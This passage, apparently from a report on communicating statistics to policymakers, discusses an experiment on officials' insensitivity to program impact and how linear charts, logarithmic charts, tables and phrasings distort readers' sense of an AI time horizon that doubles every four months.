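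Officials can also underreact to the size of an effect. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment with US federal employees. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programs, which differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and whether they achieved the final goal or only a step toward it. The employees then named the highest cost at which they would support each program.

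Toma and Bell measured the response as an elasticity, where 1 would mean that the employees valued a program with ten times the impact ten times as much. They tried two aids. One showed two similar programs side by side, and the other added the annual cost per person affected.

| Presentation | Elasticity | Increase in value when impact rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| One program at a time | 0.33 | 2.1-fold |
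| Two programs side by side | 0.59 | 3.9-fold |
| Annual cost per person added | 0.53 | 3.4-fold |

An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because officials may care about things other than impact, such as who benefits. But those preferences can't explain why the aids worked. The cost per person added no new information, since anyone could have calculated it from the description, so the officials had apparently found the original numbers hard to use.

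For AI figures, this suggests putting this year's time horizon next to last year's, or describing 40 hours as a working week. Nobody appears to have tested whether either would help officials.

### One series in four forms

Suppose the time horizon of the best AI model starts at one hour and doubles every four months for two years. The first two columns below show the figures an official might receive in a table. The other two show how high each point would be on a chart 100 millimeters tall, with either a linear axis from 0 to 64 hours or a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 hours.

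| Month | Time horizon | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 mm | 0 mm |
| 4 | 2 hours | 3 mm | 15 mm |
| 8 | 4 hours | 6 mm | 30 mm |
| 12 | 8 hours | 13 mm | 45 mm |
| 16 | 16 hours | 25 mm | 60 mm |
| 20 | 32 hours | 50 mm | 75 mm |
| 24 | 64 hours | 100 mm | 90 mm |

On a linear axis, the line climbs only 11 millimeters in the first year and 87 in the second. A reader will easily conclude that little happened for a year and then something changed, although the doubling time was the same throughout. Readers may also forecast too low, because extending the line at its latest slope of 32 hours every four months gives 160 hours a year later, while continued doubling gives 512. The chart does correctly show that the second year added far more hours than the first.

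On a logarithmic axis, every step is 15 millimeters high, so the steady pace is obvious. But a reader may think that each step added the same number of hours, when the first added one and the last added 32. Values between the labeled marks are also easy to misread. The point for 32 hours is halfway between 10 and 100, so someone who treats the axis as linear will read it as 55. If the line continues for another year, it will reach 512 hours, which the same reader would read as about 740.

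Readers of a table don't have to interpret an axis, but they have to find the pattern themselves. Someone who sees 32 hours followed by 64 may expect 96 next, instead of 128. The error is larger if the table has only one row a year. A rise from 8 to 64 hours may then lead readers to expect 120 hours a year later, instead of 512. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, presenting growth in tables did not reduce the bias in earlier experiments. Adding rows for the next few doublings, labeled as projections, would probably help, as the intermediate steps did in the study by Lammers and colleagues.

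"The time horizon is growing by 19% a month" is accurate. At that rate it will grow eightfold in a year, but a reader who adds 19% twelve times will expect it to a little more than triple. "It doubles every four months" makes that mistake less likely. "If this pace continues, it will pass a working month of 167 hours in five and a half months" requires no calculation, but someone quoting it may well leave out the opening condition, as happened with RAND's electricity figures.
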